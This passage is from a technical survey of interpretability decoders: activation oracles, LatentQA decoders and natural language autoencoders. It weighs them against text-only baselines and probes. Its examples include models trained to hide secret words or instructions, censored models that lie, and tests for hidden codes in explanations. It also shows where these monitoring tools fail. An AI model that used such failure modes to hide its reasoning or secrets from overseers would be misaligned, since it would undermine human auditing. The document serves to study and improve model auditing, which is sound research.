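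Bauer and colleagues trained a control model on the same questions as their oracle, but gave it all the text up to the relevant point instead of activations. It performed about as well as the oracle, although they ran this comparison early in the project and don't regard it as strong evidence. They say that if the result held on every task, oracles would be no better than a model that reads the text for monitoring a model's behaviour, but could still show whether a particular activation contains something and help to audit different models.

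### The same criticism of probes

A linear probe may also succeed by detecting words in the input. The usual control is to train a classifier on the text itself, using the same labels. These classifiers often use n-grams, which are short sequences of words.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) tests probes that predict which capabilities a user's query calls for. On 220 queries with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B got the targeted attribute right 79.1% of the time. An n-gram classifier and a classifier based on sentence embeddings (vectors that summarise whole sentences) both scored about 62%.

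The result depends on the attribute. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) compares probes with word-frequency classifiers at recognising the steps in a model's reasoning. The probes did better overall in all three models, but the word-frequency classifiers were slightly better at spotting where a model splits a problem into parts, because models tend to use stock phrases when they do this.

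*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that n-gram classifiers detect malicious input about as well as probes do. Its own probes instead predict when a safety classifier has made a mistake. They caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier missed, while n-gram features caught 7% to 56%. The probes led by at least 21.6 points in all six combinations of classifier and dataset.

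These are much weaker text baselines than the one Li and colleagues used. An n-gram classifier can't follow an argument or recognise irony, so beating it shows only that the activation holds more than the choice of words, which would be true of any model that understood the text. The equivalent control for a probe is a capable language model that reads the text, like GPT-5.2 in the tests by Ivanova and colleagues, where it beat the probes on some tasks and lost on others. A tie matters less for a probe, though, because a probe takes almost no compute to run on activations that the target model computes anyway.

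### Why a model is about to backtrack

Reasoning models often write "Wait" and revisit an earlier step. Researchers want to know why, and the reason may not appear in the preceding text.

For *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write 2,000 chains of reasoning about arithmetic problems. A language-model judge flagged the points where Qwen backtracked or changed its approach, and the researchers kept those where the preceding text did not make the reason obvious. In one case, Qwen concluded that the answer was −4006 and then decided to verify the last step. The oracle received activations from only a few tokens, such as "-4006.", and had to say whether Qwen was missing information, uncertain about something or considering alternatives, and if so, what.

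| Stage | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 2,300 | |
| Oracle's answer correct and specific | 230 | about 10% |
| Still counted after removing those a text-only model could answer | 100 | about 5% |

Jakkli and colleagues also ran two text baselines. A language model got 0 of 181 cases right when given only the selected tokens, and 51 when also given the user's prompt. They say that the oracle outperformed both baselines, although nearby text could explain a meaningful share of its success.

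It is unclear how the oracle outperformed the second baseline. If the 181 cases were a random sample, the baseline's 51 correct answers would give it a 28% success rate, nearly three times the oracle's. The claim makes sense if the 181 were cases the oracle had already got right, but then the oracle would be certain to win, because the sample would exclude every turn where it failed and a text reader might have succeeded. Running both on all 2,300 turns would show which is more accurate.

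The remaining 100 answers are also uncertain evidence. They make up 4.3% of the turns, and a judge that wrongly accepted one answer in 23 would produce about as many. Grading the oracle's answers against the reasons for other, randomly chosen turns would show how often the judge makes this mistake. But the filter is strict, since it discards an answer that the oracle did read from the activations if the text also gives it.

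In a follow-up, Jakkli and colleagues edited the earlier reasoning so that the model backtracked for a different reason, but kept the selected tokens the same. The oracle gave the new reason in 8 of 15 cases. In one, the model had checked a multiplication with an algebraic identity, and after the edit it checked only the last digit. The oracle's answer changed from algebraic identities to uncertainty "beyond the last digit", so the activations at ". Wait," evidently carried information about the earlier reasoning. But in all eight cases the oracle repeated a keyword from just before the selected tokens, as text inversion would.

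The backtracking test in which Bauer and colleagues' oracle improved with more activations also had a text baseline, an ordinary Qwen3-8B that could read the full text. Bauer and colleagues give these average scores for correctness, out of 5:

| Activations from | Oracle's score |
|---|---|
| The last token | 1.26 |
| The last 5 tokens | 1.54 |
| The last 20 tokens | 1.94, about level with the text reader |
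| The last 50 tokens | 2.10, above the text reader |

This is some of the best evidence that an oracle can give a user information that the text doesn't. The lead over a full-text reader matters more than the rise with more activations, which isn't enough by itself because longer spans also make the text easier to recover, as Li and colleagues' BLEU scores show. But the lead is only about 0.16 points, and 2.10 out of 5 is still a poor score. The text reader was also an ordinary model with no special training, so a stronger model, or one with the oracle's training, might do better.

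The results of these experiments depend heavily on which text the baseline sees. Jakkli and colleagues also gave the oracle 15 multiple-choice questions about why the target model had changed course. The oracle got 66% right, while a language model that saw only tokens such as ". Wait" got 47%, a gap of about three questions. This baseline was too weak, because an activation at "Wait" can carry information from all the text before it. Showing that an oracle is more useful than reading the text requires a baseline that sees everything the target model has read by that point.

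### Oracles without activations

An oracle is a language model with its own knowledge, so it may be able to answer without any activations. Jakkli and colleagues found this when they asked an oracle about topics that Chinese models censor. They had shown earlier that Qwen models know facts about these topics but lie about them or refuse to discuss them, and they hoped an oracle could detect this.

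The tests covered Falun Gong, the Tiananmen Square protests and the detention of Uyghurs, with three tests for each topic. The oracle detected censorship in 5 of the 9 tests with the activations and in 7 without them. An ordinary Qwen model that read the conversation detected it in 5. A difference of two tests means little, but there is no sign that the activations helped.

The oracle is a fine-tuned Qwen model, so its weights already contain the facts that the target model censors. Jakkli and colleagues also suspect that oracle training weakened the model's censorship, because the oracle gave the censored facts more readily when it had no activations. The conference version of their work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that every evaluation of an oracle include tasks that text inversion cannot solve and a run without activations.

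A bad score without activations is harder to interpret than a good one, because an oracle that never saw an empty placeholder in training may produce nonsense when given one, even if it could have guessed the answer. Injecting activations from an unrelated text is safer because it keeps the input in its usual form. If the answer stays the same, it didn't come from the activations. Bauer and colleagues used this swap in the rewards for an experimental round of reinforcement learning, but the training improved some scores and lowered others.

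A misleading question can make a decoder answer wrongly even when it has the right activations. Li and colleagues gave their LatentQA decoder activations from the phrase about the New Zealand coin and added a false suggestion to the question. The decoder still answered with the New Zealand dollar when the forint was suggested tentatively, but it answered with the shekel when the question was worded to say that the currency must be the shekel. Across the six relations, such suggestions lowered its accuracy much more than harmless rewording did.

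### Questions that resist text inversion

Since Karvonen and colleagues had trained their oracles to recover text, Bauer and colleagues tried to write training questions that an oracle couldn't answer with this skill alone. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a chain of thought written by the target model in two and write a question about the second part. The oracle receives activations from the first part only. They told Sonnet to choose a question that would be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. In the abstract of their conference paper, Bauer and colleagues call these two aims targetedness and solvability.

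Suppose the first part ends with "So the trip takes 40 minutes", and in the second part the model corrects itself for confusing miles with kilometres. A suitable question would be "What is the model about to correct?" The oracle can't answer by repeating the first part, though it might recover the distances and detect the mistake itself. Sonnet has no access to the activations, so it can't check whether they contain the answer. Some questions may therefore still reward guessing, which Bauer and colleagues criticized in the LatentQA data.

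They tested the resulting oracles on AObench, a set of eleven evaluations they built for the purpose. The overall score is adjusted so that guessing should give about 0. The original training recipe scored 0.244, and replacing the LatentQA questions with the new ones raised this to 0.310. Changing only the source of the context-prediction text, from web pages to the target model's own reasoning, gave 0.274. The full recipe, which also uses activations from five neighbouring layers and injects them at twice the strength, scored 0.435. However, the conference abstract reports that using several layers lowered the training loss without a substantial gain on the evaluations.

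AObench is only partly resistant to text inversion. In one evaluation, the oracle must predict the answer the model would give to an exam question if someone interrupted its reasoning. Another uses a model that is keeping a word secret. In both cases, the answer need not appear in the text. But the overall score also includes identifying the subject of a problem, which an oracle can do by recovering a few words of it. Several evaluations measure faults such as vagueness, so an oracle can improve its score by answering more clearly, without extracting more information from the activations.

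Bauer and colleagues single out an evaluation in which the oracle receives activations from identical tokens in different contexts, and passes if its answers differ meaningfully. An oracle that recognises only the selected tokens would fail. An oracle could still pass through text inversion, because activations carry traces of the earlier text, which differs between the contexts. It could also pass with wrong answers, as long as they differ meaningfully. The overall scores compare oracles only with each other, so they don't show whether the best oracle would beat a model that reads the text.

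Text inversion is much easier to rule out if the text stays the same and the target model changes. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this with sets of three models, each fine-tuned from the same base model to hint at a different secret word. All three process the same user message in the same chat format. The half of an autoencoder that describes activations in text, trained only on the base model, gives a different answer for each model's activations, so the differences must come from the models.

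## Tests whose answer is not in the text

A model that reads the text can match a decoder whenever the text is enough to answer the question. Researchers have tried two ways of ruling this out. One is to train new facts or a secret into the target model, so that the answer exists only in its weights. The other is to keep the same words but change the state in which the model processes them.

### Invented people

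Li and colleagues used PersonaQA, a dataset about fictional people. Each person has a name, a country, and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They fine-tuned a target model on invented biographies and interviews containing these facts. They then ran the model on text that gave only a person's name, and asked a decoder about that person's other attributes. The decoder had no access to the biographies.

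A name can hint at a person's attributes, so PersonaQA has three versions. In the original, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose attributes to suit each name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket. PersonaQA-Shuffled reassigns the same attributes at random, so Aziz now comes from France and likes Argentine barbecue and skiing. PersonaQA-Fantasy uses invented names and attributes, such as Gravos Brixuna, who comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

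The table gives average accuracy over the six attributes. The text-only model is the usual input-only baseline, which here receives only the name and the question.

| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the original version, the LatentQA decoder named the right country 72% of the time, twice as often as the text-only model. When it was tested on another copy of the target that had learned the shuffled facts in the same way, it got only 3% of the countries right. Its scores went up when Li and colleagues marked its answers about the shuffled people against the original attributes. The decoder was evidently recovering the name and answering as the name suggests, rather than reading what the target had learned. Its lead over the text-only model on the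 original version may come partly from its training in short answers, since the marking covers only the first 20 tokens.

The zeros on the fantasy version are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues questioned the target directly and confirmed that it had learned the facts. However, to score a point the decoder had to write a word such as "zephyrball", which it had never encountered. The target's later layers might be able to identify the sport from an activation that gives another model no information about how to spell its name. The decoder could therefore fail because it doesn't extract the fact or because it has no word for it. Offering the decoder four invented sports to choose from would not fully separate these explanations, but if it chose well, that would show that some of the information had reached it.

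### Teaching the decoder the same facts

To give the decoder the missing vocabulary, Li and colleagues next made a larger fantasy dataset, with 200 people and at most ten values for each attribute, and fine-tuned the decoder's underlying model on it before the usual LatentQA training. They also trained a logistic probe on the target's activations for 160 of the people and tested it on the other 40.

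| Attribute | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder | Logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Food | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Music genre | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Sport | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Board game | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

The decoders now gave some right answers, but these could have come from the decoders' own training. To check this, Li and colleagues ran a reverse test. They kept the decoder trained on the fantasy facts, but the target was an ordinary Llama model that had not been trained on them. The text still contained the invented names. The decoder's accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.50.

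Averaging each experiment over the six attributes makes the pattern plain.

| Target knows the facts | Decoder knows the facts | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| No | Yes | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The first row comes from the smaller dataset, so it is not strictly comparable with the other two. In those two rows, the decoders did slightly better with the target that lacked the relevant knowledge. These results show no sign that the target's knowledge contributed to any answer. The simplest explanation is that the decoder recovers the name from the activation and supplies the rest from its own knowledge.

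Li and colleagues say that a faithful decoder should have scored zero in the reverse test. That is a little too strict, because these decoders always give an answer, and a blind guess among ten equally common values is right 10% of the time. The LatentQA decoder scored 0.12 on countries, which is close to that rate, but its 0.45 on food is too high for blind guessing unless one food was much more common than the rest.

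### Whether so weak a probe can serve as a yardstick

The probe averaged 0.25, about the same as the LatentQA decoder. These numbers don't support the conclusion that the decoder extracts everything a linear readout can.

The roughly 600 test activations come from only 40 people, about 15 each, and activations for the same person are not independent. An accuracy of 0.25 therefore has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Three of the six differences between the probe and the LatentQA decoder are smaller than that, and all six are smaller than twice that. The Patchscopes scores are higher partly because the method gets one attempt per receiving layer.

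The probe was also trained on only 160 people, or about 16 for each value of an attribute, although each activation has thousands of entries. It could succeed on a new person only if the target represents "likes zephyrball" in much the same direction for everyone who likes it. If the target instead stores each person's tastes separately and retrieves them when asked, the probe might fail even if the target can recall every fact.

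The probe's one advantage is that it started with no knowledge of the people. Li and colleagues point out that if the probe does better than chance, the information is more likely to come from the activations. A probe score above chance therefore gives a lower bound on what the activations contain, though they may contain more than a low score shows. The decoder's score doesn't give a lower bound because the decoder had learned the answers elsewhere, so equal scores from the two don't mean the same thing.

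Fitting the same probe to the ordinary Llama model would be a useful control in the reverse test. That model had never learned the facts, so the probe's score would give the guessing rate, including the effects of quirks in the labels. Subtracting that rate from 0.25 would show how much the fine-tuning had added. A stronger benchmark would need many more people and fewer values, such as several thousand invented names and two sports.

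Li and colleagues also suggest a benchmark of inputs on which the target model and the decoder's underlying model give different answers. If the decoder's answer moves towards the target's when it receives the target's activations, the decoder is probably reading something about the target. Such inputs could be found without fine-tuning by using models with different training cut-off dates.

### Activation oracles and the shuffled facts

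Karvonen and colleagues tried their oracles on a version of the same test. The original dataset was not public, so they built their own with advice from its creators. It has 100 people with shuffled attributes, and 500 biographies and interviews for each. They preferred the shuffled version to the fantasy one because using real words removes the spelling problem. The target read "My name is" followed by a name, and the oracle, trained only on the unmodified model, answered questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?"

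For the three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% before any oracle training to about 14% after training on the full mixture. For Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%, but the wider training made no clear difference, since all the trained versions of the Claude oracle scored within error of one another. Karvonen and colleagues note that the Claude model may have absorbed the facts differently and that its oracle's training also differed in several ways.

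These scores are better than the 4% that the LatentQA decoder got on the earlier shuffled dataset, and the oracle can't have recalled the facts from its own weights. But with shuffled facts, a decoder can still guess from how common each value is, which was the reason for making a fantasy version. If football is the favourite sport of 12% of people, a decoder that always answers "football" gets 12% on that question. Oracle training could raise accuracy in this way by teaching the model to answer briefly with a likely sport or food, where an untrained model may ramble. Values in this dataset often occur only three to five times, so such guessing probably doesn't account for all of the 14%, and is even less likely to account for all of the 35%. Running the same oracle on the unmodified target's activations for the same names would measure how much accuracy comes from guessing.

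The best possible score is also unclear. The fine-tuned targets correctly answered more than 80% of open questions about the people, but only about 55% of yes/no questions, where guessing would get 50%. Karvonen and colleagues take this as a sign that the facts may not be robustly encoded in the activations. The result may have more to do with timing. When they saved the target's activations, it had processed only a name, with no question about food, so it may not yet have looked up the answer, even if it could do so when asked.

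For the reasons above, we can't judge from the earlier probes' 25% how close the oracle came to the limit. In the yes/no tests by Karvonen and colleagues, the oracles for the Llama and Qwen models answered questions about the people better than the fine-tuned targets did themselves. The oracles had practised on hundreds of thousands of yes/no examples, whereas the targets were fine-tuned on biographies and interviews. The oracles' better results may therefore reflect skill with the format, but they still had to get the facts from the targets.

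### Secret words and hidden instructions

Secrets are simpler than biographies because each model has only one. Karvonen and colleagues used three sets of models that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to hide something. The Taboo models, twenty copies of Gemma 2 9B, each give hints about a secret word without saying it. Others assume that the user is a man, or that the user is a woman, but deny knowing the user's gender. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters follows an extra instruction written in its prompt in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, but refuses to reveal what the instruction says.

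The target received a direct request such as "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" and the oracle had to answer from the target's activations. The rival methods came from Cywiński and colleagues, who had tuned pipelines by hand for each task. These pipelines included white-box tools, which use the model's internals.

| Task | Oracle | Best white-box rival |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 21% | 4% |
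| Encoded instruction | 59% | 52% |

The strongest white-box methods on these two tasks were based on the logit lens. The oracle identified the user's gender correctly 97% of the time when it received the whole prompt and 99.5% of the time when it received the last ten tokens. Guessing would be right half the time. Karvonen and colleagues also compared the oracle with black-box methods, which only prompt the model. The best of those had the model complete a sentence such as "The secret is", and the oracle matched or beat that method on two of the three tasks.

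The encoded instruction doesn't quite belong in this section because it is in the prompt, and anyone who recognises base64 can decode it. An input-only baseline might therefore solve the task, and so might an oracle that recovered the encoded characters and decoded them itself. The secret word is a stricter test because it exists only in the weights.

The result on secret words depends considerably on which activations the decoder receives. A decoder trained only on LatentQA data scored 4.4% when given activations from the whole prompt and 21.6% when given only the activation from the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. This difference is as large as the oracle's entire lead over the white-box rivals. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that someone auditing an unfamiliar model has no labelled cases to help them choose the token.

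Natural language autoencoders have passed the cleanest test of this kind, in which three copies of a model each hide a different word and process the same text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* ran this test on four open models with the words "moon", "ship" and "snow", for a total of twelve copies. It generated a description at every token of 96 conversations per base model.

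| Base model | Own secret, all tokens | Own secret, identical text | Another copy's secret, identical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.8% | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.8% | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.8% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 13.5% | 0.3% |

The percentages are shares of tokens at which the description contains the word. "Identical text" covers the user's message and the chat format, which are the same for all three copies of a base model. None of the four prompts used to request the secret contains any of the three words, and a secret appears anywhere in only 3 of the 384 conversations. At one token of a prompt requesting the secret word, the description for one Gemma copy included trivia about the moon, the description for the second included word associations for "ship", and the description for the third included vocabulary about snow, ice and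 weather.

The text and the describing model were the same each time, so the different answers must come from the targets. A probe could also tell the three copies apart, but someone would first have to collect labelled activations from each, and the probe would not produce the word "moon" on its own.

The table doesn't show how easily a person who didn't know the secret could find it. The only wrong words it counts are the secrets of the other two copies. The description that mentions the moon also includes the guess "opposite of the sun", so a reader might choose "sun". A word that recurs in a quarter of the descriptions would probably stand out, but a fair test would be to have someone name the secret from the descriptions alone.

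These figures also can't be compared with the oracle's 21%, because the two studies used different models and one measured the share of correct answers while the other measured the share of tokens at which a word appears.

### A trace that is unusually easy to read

All these secrets come from fine-tuning on one narrow subject, which may make them far easier to find than anything a model picks up in ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces in activation differences*. In its simplest form, the idea is that fine-tuning on a single subject adds nearly the same vector to every activation, whatever the model is reading:

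$$h_{\text{tuned}}(x)\approx h_{\text{base}}(x)+b$$

Here $x$ is the text and $b$ is a shift that depends on the fine-tuning but not on $x$. If $b$ points towards "moon", a decoder can name the secret without detecting any thought the model has about it at that moment. Under this objection, the decoder does read the activations, but its success with such models doesn't predict success with ordinary ones.

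The usual remedy is to mix in other data, so that fine-tuning is less likely to shift everything in one direction. General chat made up 90% of the training data for the Taboo and gender models. The oracle scored 21% on those Taboo models, while Bersia and Gaintseva's standard oracle scored 94% on models fine-tuned only to keep a secret. The objection predicts such a gap, but the two experiments also used different models, words and prompts, so the chat data may not be the cause.

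The autoencoder results also fit a constant shift fairly well. The secret is readable in the user's message, before the target has written any hints. For the Llama model, the descriptions name it more often there (21% of tokens) than in the reply (15%). However, every prompt asked for the secret, which could also explain why it is readable that early. Bersia and Gaintseva's results on unrelated prompts count against the simplest form of the objection. On those prompts, probes could still recognise their "leaf" model, but the standard oracle ranked "leaf" about 62,000th. The fine-tuning seems to have left a trace everywhere, but the oracle could not recover the word from it.

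A single target learned about all 100 invented people, so a constant shift is the same for every name. A decoder can't learn from it that Ahmed Hassan likes cricket and Maria Silva likes something else. At most, the shift could hint at which foods and sports are common in the dataset. The objection therefore barely applies to the oracle's success with those facts, but the open models also did worst on them, at 14%. The high scores come from secrets that belong to a whole model. This also matters for audits of models with hidden objectives, since fine-tuning usually makes the objective a property of the whole model.

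A test that takes little compute can show how much of the success depends on a constant shift. One could average the difference between the tuned and the original model's activations over many unrelated texts, subtract that average from each activation, and run the decoder again. If the decoder still names the secret when the conversation is about it, a constant shift does not explain the success. Applying the logit lens to the average would show whether the secret could be found without a decoder.

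Karvonen and colleagues concede that their target models differ from the originals in only one or a few ways, and that realistic training produces more complex changes.

### The same words in a different state

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports several tests of the second kind. They use the ordinary Qwen3-32B, with no secrets fine-tuned into it, and its released oracle.

For the first test, Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of problems. In each pair, one problem is complete and the other leaves out necessary information. For example, one gives a swimming pool's length and width (25 metres by 10 metres), while the other gives only its floor area (250 square metres). Qwen's reasoning about the incomplete problems is visibly confused. From this reasoning the researchers picked 54 fragments that do not reveal whether the problem is complete, such as "That means we only need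 to". They then asked the oracle whether the model was missing information.

| Problem | Words at the selected tokens | Oracle says information is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | From the model's own reasoning | 59% |
| Incomplete | From the model's own reasoning | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete case | 57% |

The most important comparison is between the first and third rows. The selected words are identical, but in the third row they follow an incomplete problem and Qwen's own confused reasoning. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of the 54 pairs. Any sensitivity to the model's confusion that the 78% in the second row might suggest disappears when the words are the same. Jakkli and colleagues conclude that the oracle may be relying largely on surface cues.

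The oracle also failed to identify what was missing. The post's summary says the oracle identified the source of the confusion in 1 of 54 cases, but the results section says 0 of 54. The second figure is probably right, because the results section also says that the oracle never identified the missing information, and the 1 could easily refer to the single pair in which the verdict changed. If the percentages are shares of the 54 fragments, 59% is 32 fragments and 57% is 31, so in that pair the oracle wrongly reported missing information for the complete problem and not for the incomplete one.

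This is good evidence that an oracle's yes/no verdict can fail to reflect a difference in the target's situation, but weaker evidence that the oracle misses something in the activations, because nobody checked that the activations encode the difference. Qwen may not represent "this problem is incomplete" while processing a phrase like "No, because it's a". The copied words also come from confident reasoning and might briefly put the model in the same state. A linear probe could test this. If it separated the first and third rows on held-out problems, the oracle would be missing linearly readable information. If it did not, the activations might not encode the difference. The oracle's logit margins would also help, since they can shift without changing any verdict.

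The oracle did better on the edited-reasoning test described earlier, scoring 8 of 15, but in all eight successes it repeated a nearby word. In five of the failures it gave the same answer as before the edit, and in the other two it changed to a wrong one. The oracle is good at recovering nearby words. When it had to predict the tokens before a passage of reasoning, it scored 0.45 on F1, a measure of overlap with the right tokens, while a language model that saw only the passage scored 0.20.

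Both tests hold the text fixed only at the selected tokens. The earlier text differs, and attention can carry information about it to those tokens, so a decoder can pass by recovering the earlier text. A failure is therefore more informative than a success. Holding all the text fixed requires changing the model itself, as in the three Gemma copies, or changing its activations while it runs.

### An answer the model has not yet written

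Another approach is to ask about something the model is about to write. Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen arithmetic problems with its reasoning switched off and asked the oracle which number Qwen was about to write. They gave the oracle activations from either the whole prompt or only the formatting tokens before the reply.

The true answers included −8369, 909, 2408 and 138. The oracle replied "the number 10" every time to one wording of the question. It usually replied with 12 to another wording, and once with 123456789. It repeated the same few numbers even for 1 + 1.

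A long answer may be an unfair test, because a model usually writes a number in pieces and may not have worked out the later pieces before it writes the first. Qwen might also get some of these problems wrong without written reasoning, in which case the number it is about to produce is not the true answer. Neither explanation applies to 1 + 1, but if the later layers do the sum, the answer might still be missing from the activations, which came from halfway up the network. Fitting a probe at each layer for the first digit of Qwen's actual reply would show where the answer becomes readable. Jakkli and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that the oracle may strongly favour certain numbers and rank the right one not far below them.

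### Faint steering

The oracle did much better when the researchers changed the activations themselves. Steering means adding a vector for some concept to a model's activations as it runs:

$$h' = h+\alpha v$$

Jakkli and colleagues steered a model with a vector $v$ for pirates, raising the strength $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. At 0.5 the model wrote "Ahoy, matey!", and at 1 it produced only a string of fours and the oracle's replies were empty. At 0.15 the text was nearly the same as without steering, and a language model that read it noticed no change, but the oracle described the steered model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea" and as cheerful and mischievous in an unusual way.

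Here the visible text is almost constant and only the internal state differs, so neither reading nor text inversion explains the oracle's answer. However, the demonstration used only one vector, and the post doesn't quote the oracle's replies at zero strength, so we can't tell how often it mentions the sea without steering. Pirates were also a favorable choice, because Karvonen and colleagues list acting like a pirate as an example of the personas in the oracle's training data.

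Steering also adds a direction with a clear meaning to the activation at every token, which is just what an oracle is built to describe. This is the same kind of constant shift as $b$ in the fine-tuned models, but added by hand. Jakkli and colleagues draw this connection and suggest that it may explain why oracles do so well on models with planted secrets. A linear probe can easily detect such a shift, since moving an activation by $\alpha v$ changes the probe's score by $\alpha\, w\cdot v$ whatever the text. But to fit the probe, someone would first have to suspect that the steered concept was pirates.

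## Explanations trained to reconstruct activations

Most decoders are trained on questions whose answers researchers already know, which limits training to attributes that someone could label. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this limit with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which are trained to write descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the description must have carried a good deal of information, but it may still omit what a linear probe can read from the same activation.

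### The training objective

Both models in an NLA start as copies of the target. The describing model receives an activation $h$ from one layer, usually about two thirds of the way up, and writes a description $z$. The rebuilding model is cut off after that same layer. It reads $z$ inside a fixed prompt, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its activation at the last token into a reconstruction $R(z)$. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two vectors:

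$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{h}\,\mathbb E_{z}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2$$

All activations are scaled to length 1 first, so the description never has to convey an activation's length. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, where $\bar h$ is the mean activation:

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E_h\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

A rebuilding model that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

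Claude Opus 4.5 writes the summaries used for the warm start, the first stage of training. It is prompted to imagine a language model reading a passage and to list the four or five features that model would use to predict what comes next. The describing model learns to write these lists, and the rebuilding model learns to predict activations from them. This stage usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. So when a finished NLA describes what the target model predicts will come next, it is using a style it learned from Claude's guesses.

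Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then train the NLAs of open models with reinforcement learning. They sample several descriptions of each activation, reward each one more the lower its squared error, and make the better ones more likely. In the same step, they adjust the rebuilding model to bring $R(z)$ closer to $h$. A penalty keeps the describing model from drifting far from its earlier way of writing. The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, this stage took a day and a half on sixteen H100s and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

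Nothing in the objective requires a description to be true, or even readable, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge.

### Two descriptions with the same score

An example shows how an attribute can go missing. Suppose an activation has three entries. The first is 3 for a text about a film and −3 for one about a restaurant. The second is 1 for a favourable text and −1 for an unfavourable one. The third is 1 for the past tense and −1 for the present. If all eight combinations are equally common, the mean is zero and the total variance is $9+1+1=11$.

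Take an unfavourable film review in the past tense, $h=(3,-1,1)$, and a rebuilding model that fills in 0 for anything the description leaves out.

| Description | Rebuilt vector | Squared error | FVE if every text is described this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A passage about a film" | (3, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.82 |
| "A past-tense passage about a film" | (3, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.91 |
| "An unfavourable passage about a film" | (3, −1, 0) | 1 | 0.91 |

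The last two descriptions reconstruct the activation equally well, but only one names the sentiment. A linear probe on the second entry gets the sentiment right every time, while a reader of the past-tense description has to guess. Including an attribute in a description reduces the squared error according to how much of the variance that attribute accounts for, which for sentiment is one eleventh. A probe can ignore the other entries, so it needs only a clear separation along one direction, even if that direction accounts for little of the variance.

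The two models could also develop a shared code. If the describing model wrote "movie" for unfavourable texts and "film" for favourable ones, the rebuilding model could recover all three entries from "A past-tense passage about a movie". The FVE would be 1, but a human reader would not know the sentiment.

### Tests for hidden codes

The descriptions do sometimes turn into a code of some kind. In early runs without the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions sometimes degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

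To look for codes in readable descriptions, they rewrote the descriptions and measured the drop in FVE. In the example above, a paraphrase that turned "movie" into "film" would have destroyed the code. Paraphrasing, translating into French and changing the order of the bullet points each lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Rewriting for coherence and condensing to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, but these edits also remove information, so the larger drops are weak evidence of a code.

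Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using 60 conversations. The test measured how far rewriting an explanation moved the reconstruction, as a fraction of the distance to the reconstruction for a different conversation. The median paraphrase moved it by 0.021. Shuffling the words moved it by 0.152, which Denamganaï attributes to a convention about word order. But English also has such conventions, and a shuffled sentence no longer shows who criticised whom, so this shift needn't indicate a private code. About 5% of the paraphrases moved the reconstruction by more than 0.25, and reading them did not reveal which ones would.

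These tests catch codes that depend on word choice but would miss codes that depend on content. If the describing model always labelled unfavourable reviews as being about boxing, a faithful French translation would keep the mention of boxing, and the rebuilding model could still recover the sentiment.

### Five evaluations with known answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked descriptions in five settings where they could anticipate which attribute an activation should contain. A grader read each description and tried to recover that attribute. The attributes included user traits implied by the context, such as gender or occupation. As the FVE rose during reinforcement learning, scores improved for the NLAs of all three target models, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

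Some gains were small. On the classification evaluation, the Opus 4.6 NLA scored 83% after the warm start, when it had learned only to write Claude-style summaries, and 86% after further training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the missing information may be absent from the activation, that the evaluation may be noisy, or that some information may be hard to put into words. They don't report a linear probe on the same activations, which would help to separate these explanations. If the probe also scored about 86%, better descriptions would probably not help much, but if it reached 98%, the descriptions would be leaving out information.

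They add that a language model given the full input would probably score highly on all five evaluations. The results therefore show whether one NLA is more informative than another, but not whether an NLA tells a user more than the input text does. FVE is also unreliable for ranking NLAs across target models. The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but the best score on four of the five evaluations, though differences between the target models make this hard to interpret.

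Another experiment casts some doubt on how much the model learns from the reconstruction stage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned four training checkpoints of the Opus 4.6 describing model on the LatentQA data to answer questions. All four did better than an ordinary Opus 4.6 with the same fine-tuning. But the checkpoint from the end of the warm start sometimes beat those trained with reinforcement learning, and a model first trained to reproduce the words preceding an activation often did about as well as any of the four.

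### Retrieval compared with linear probes

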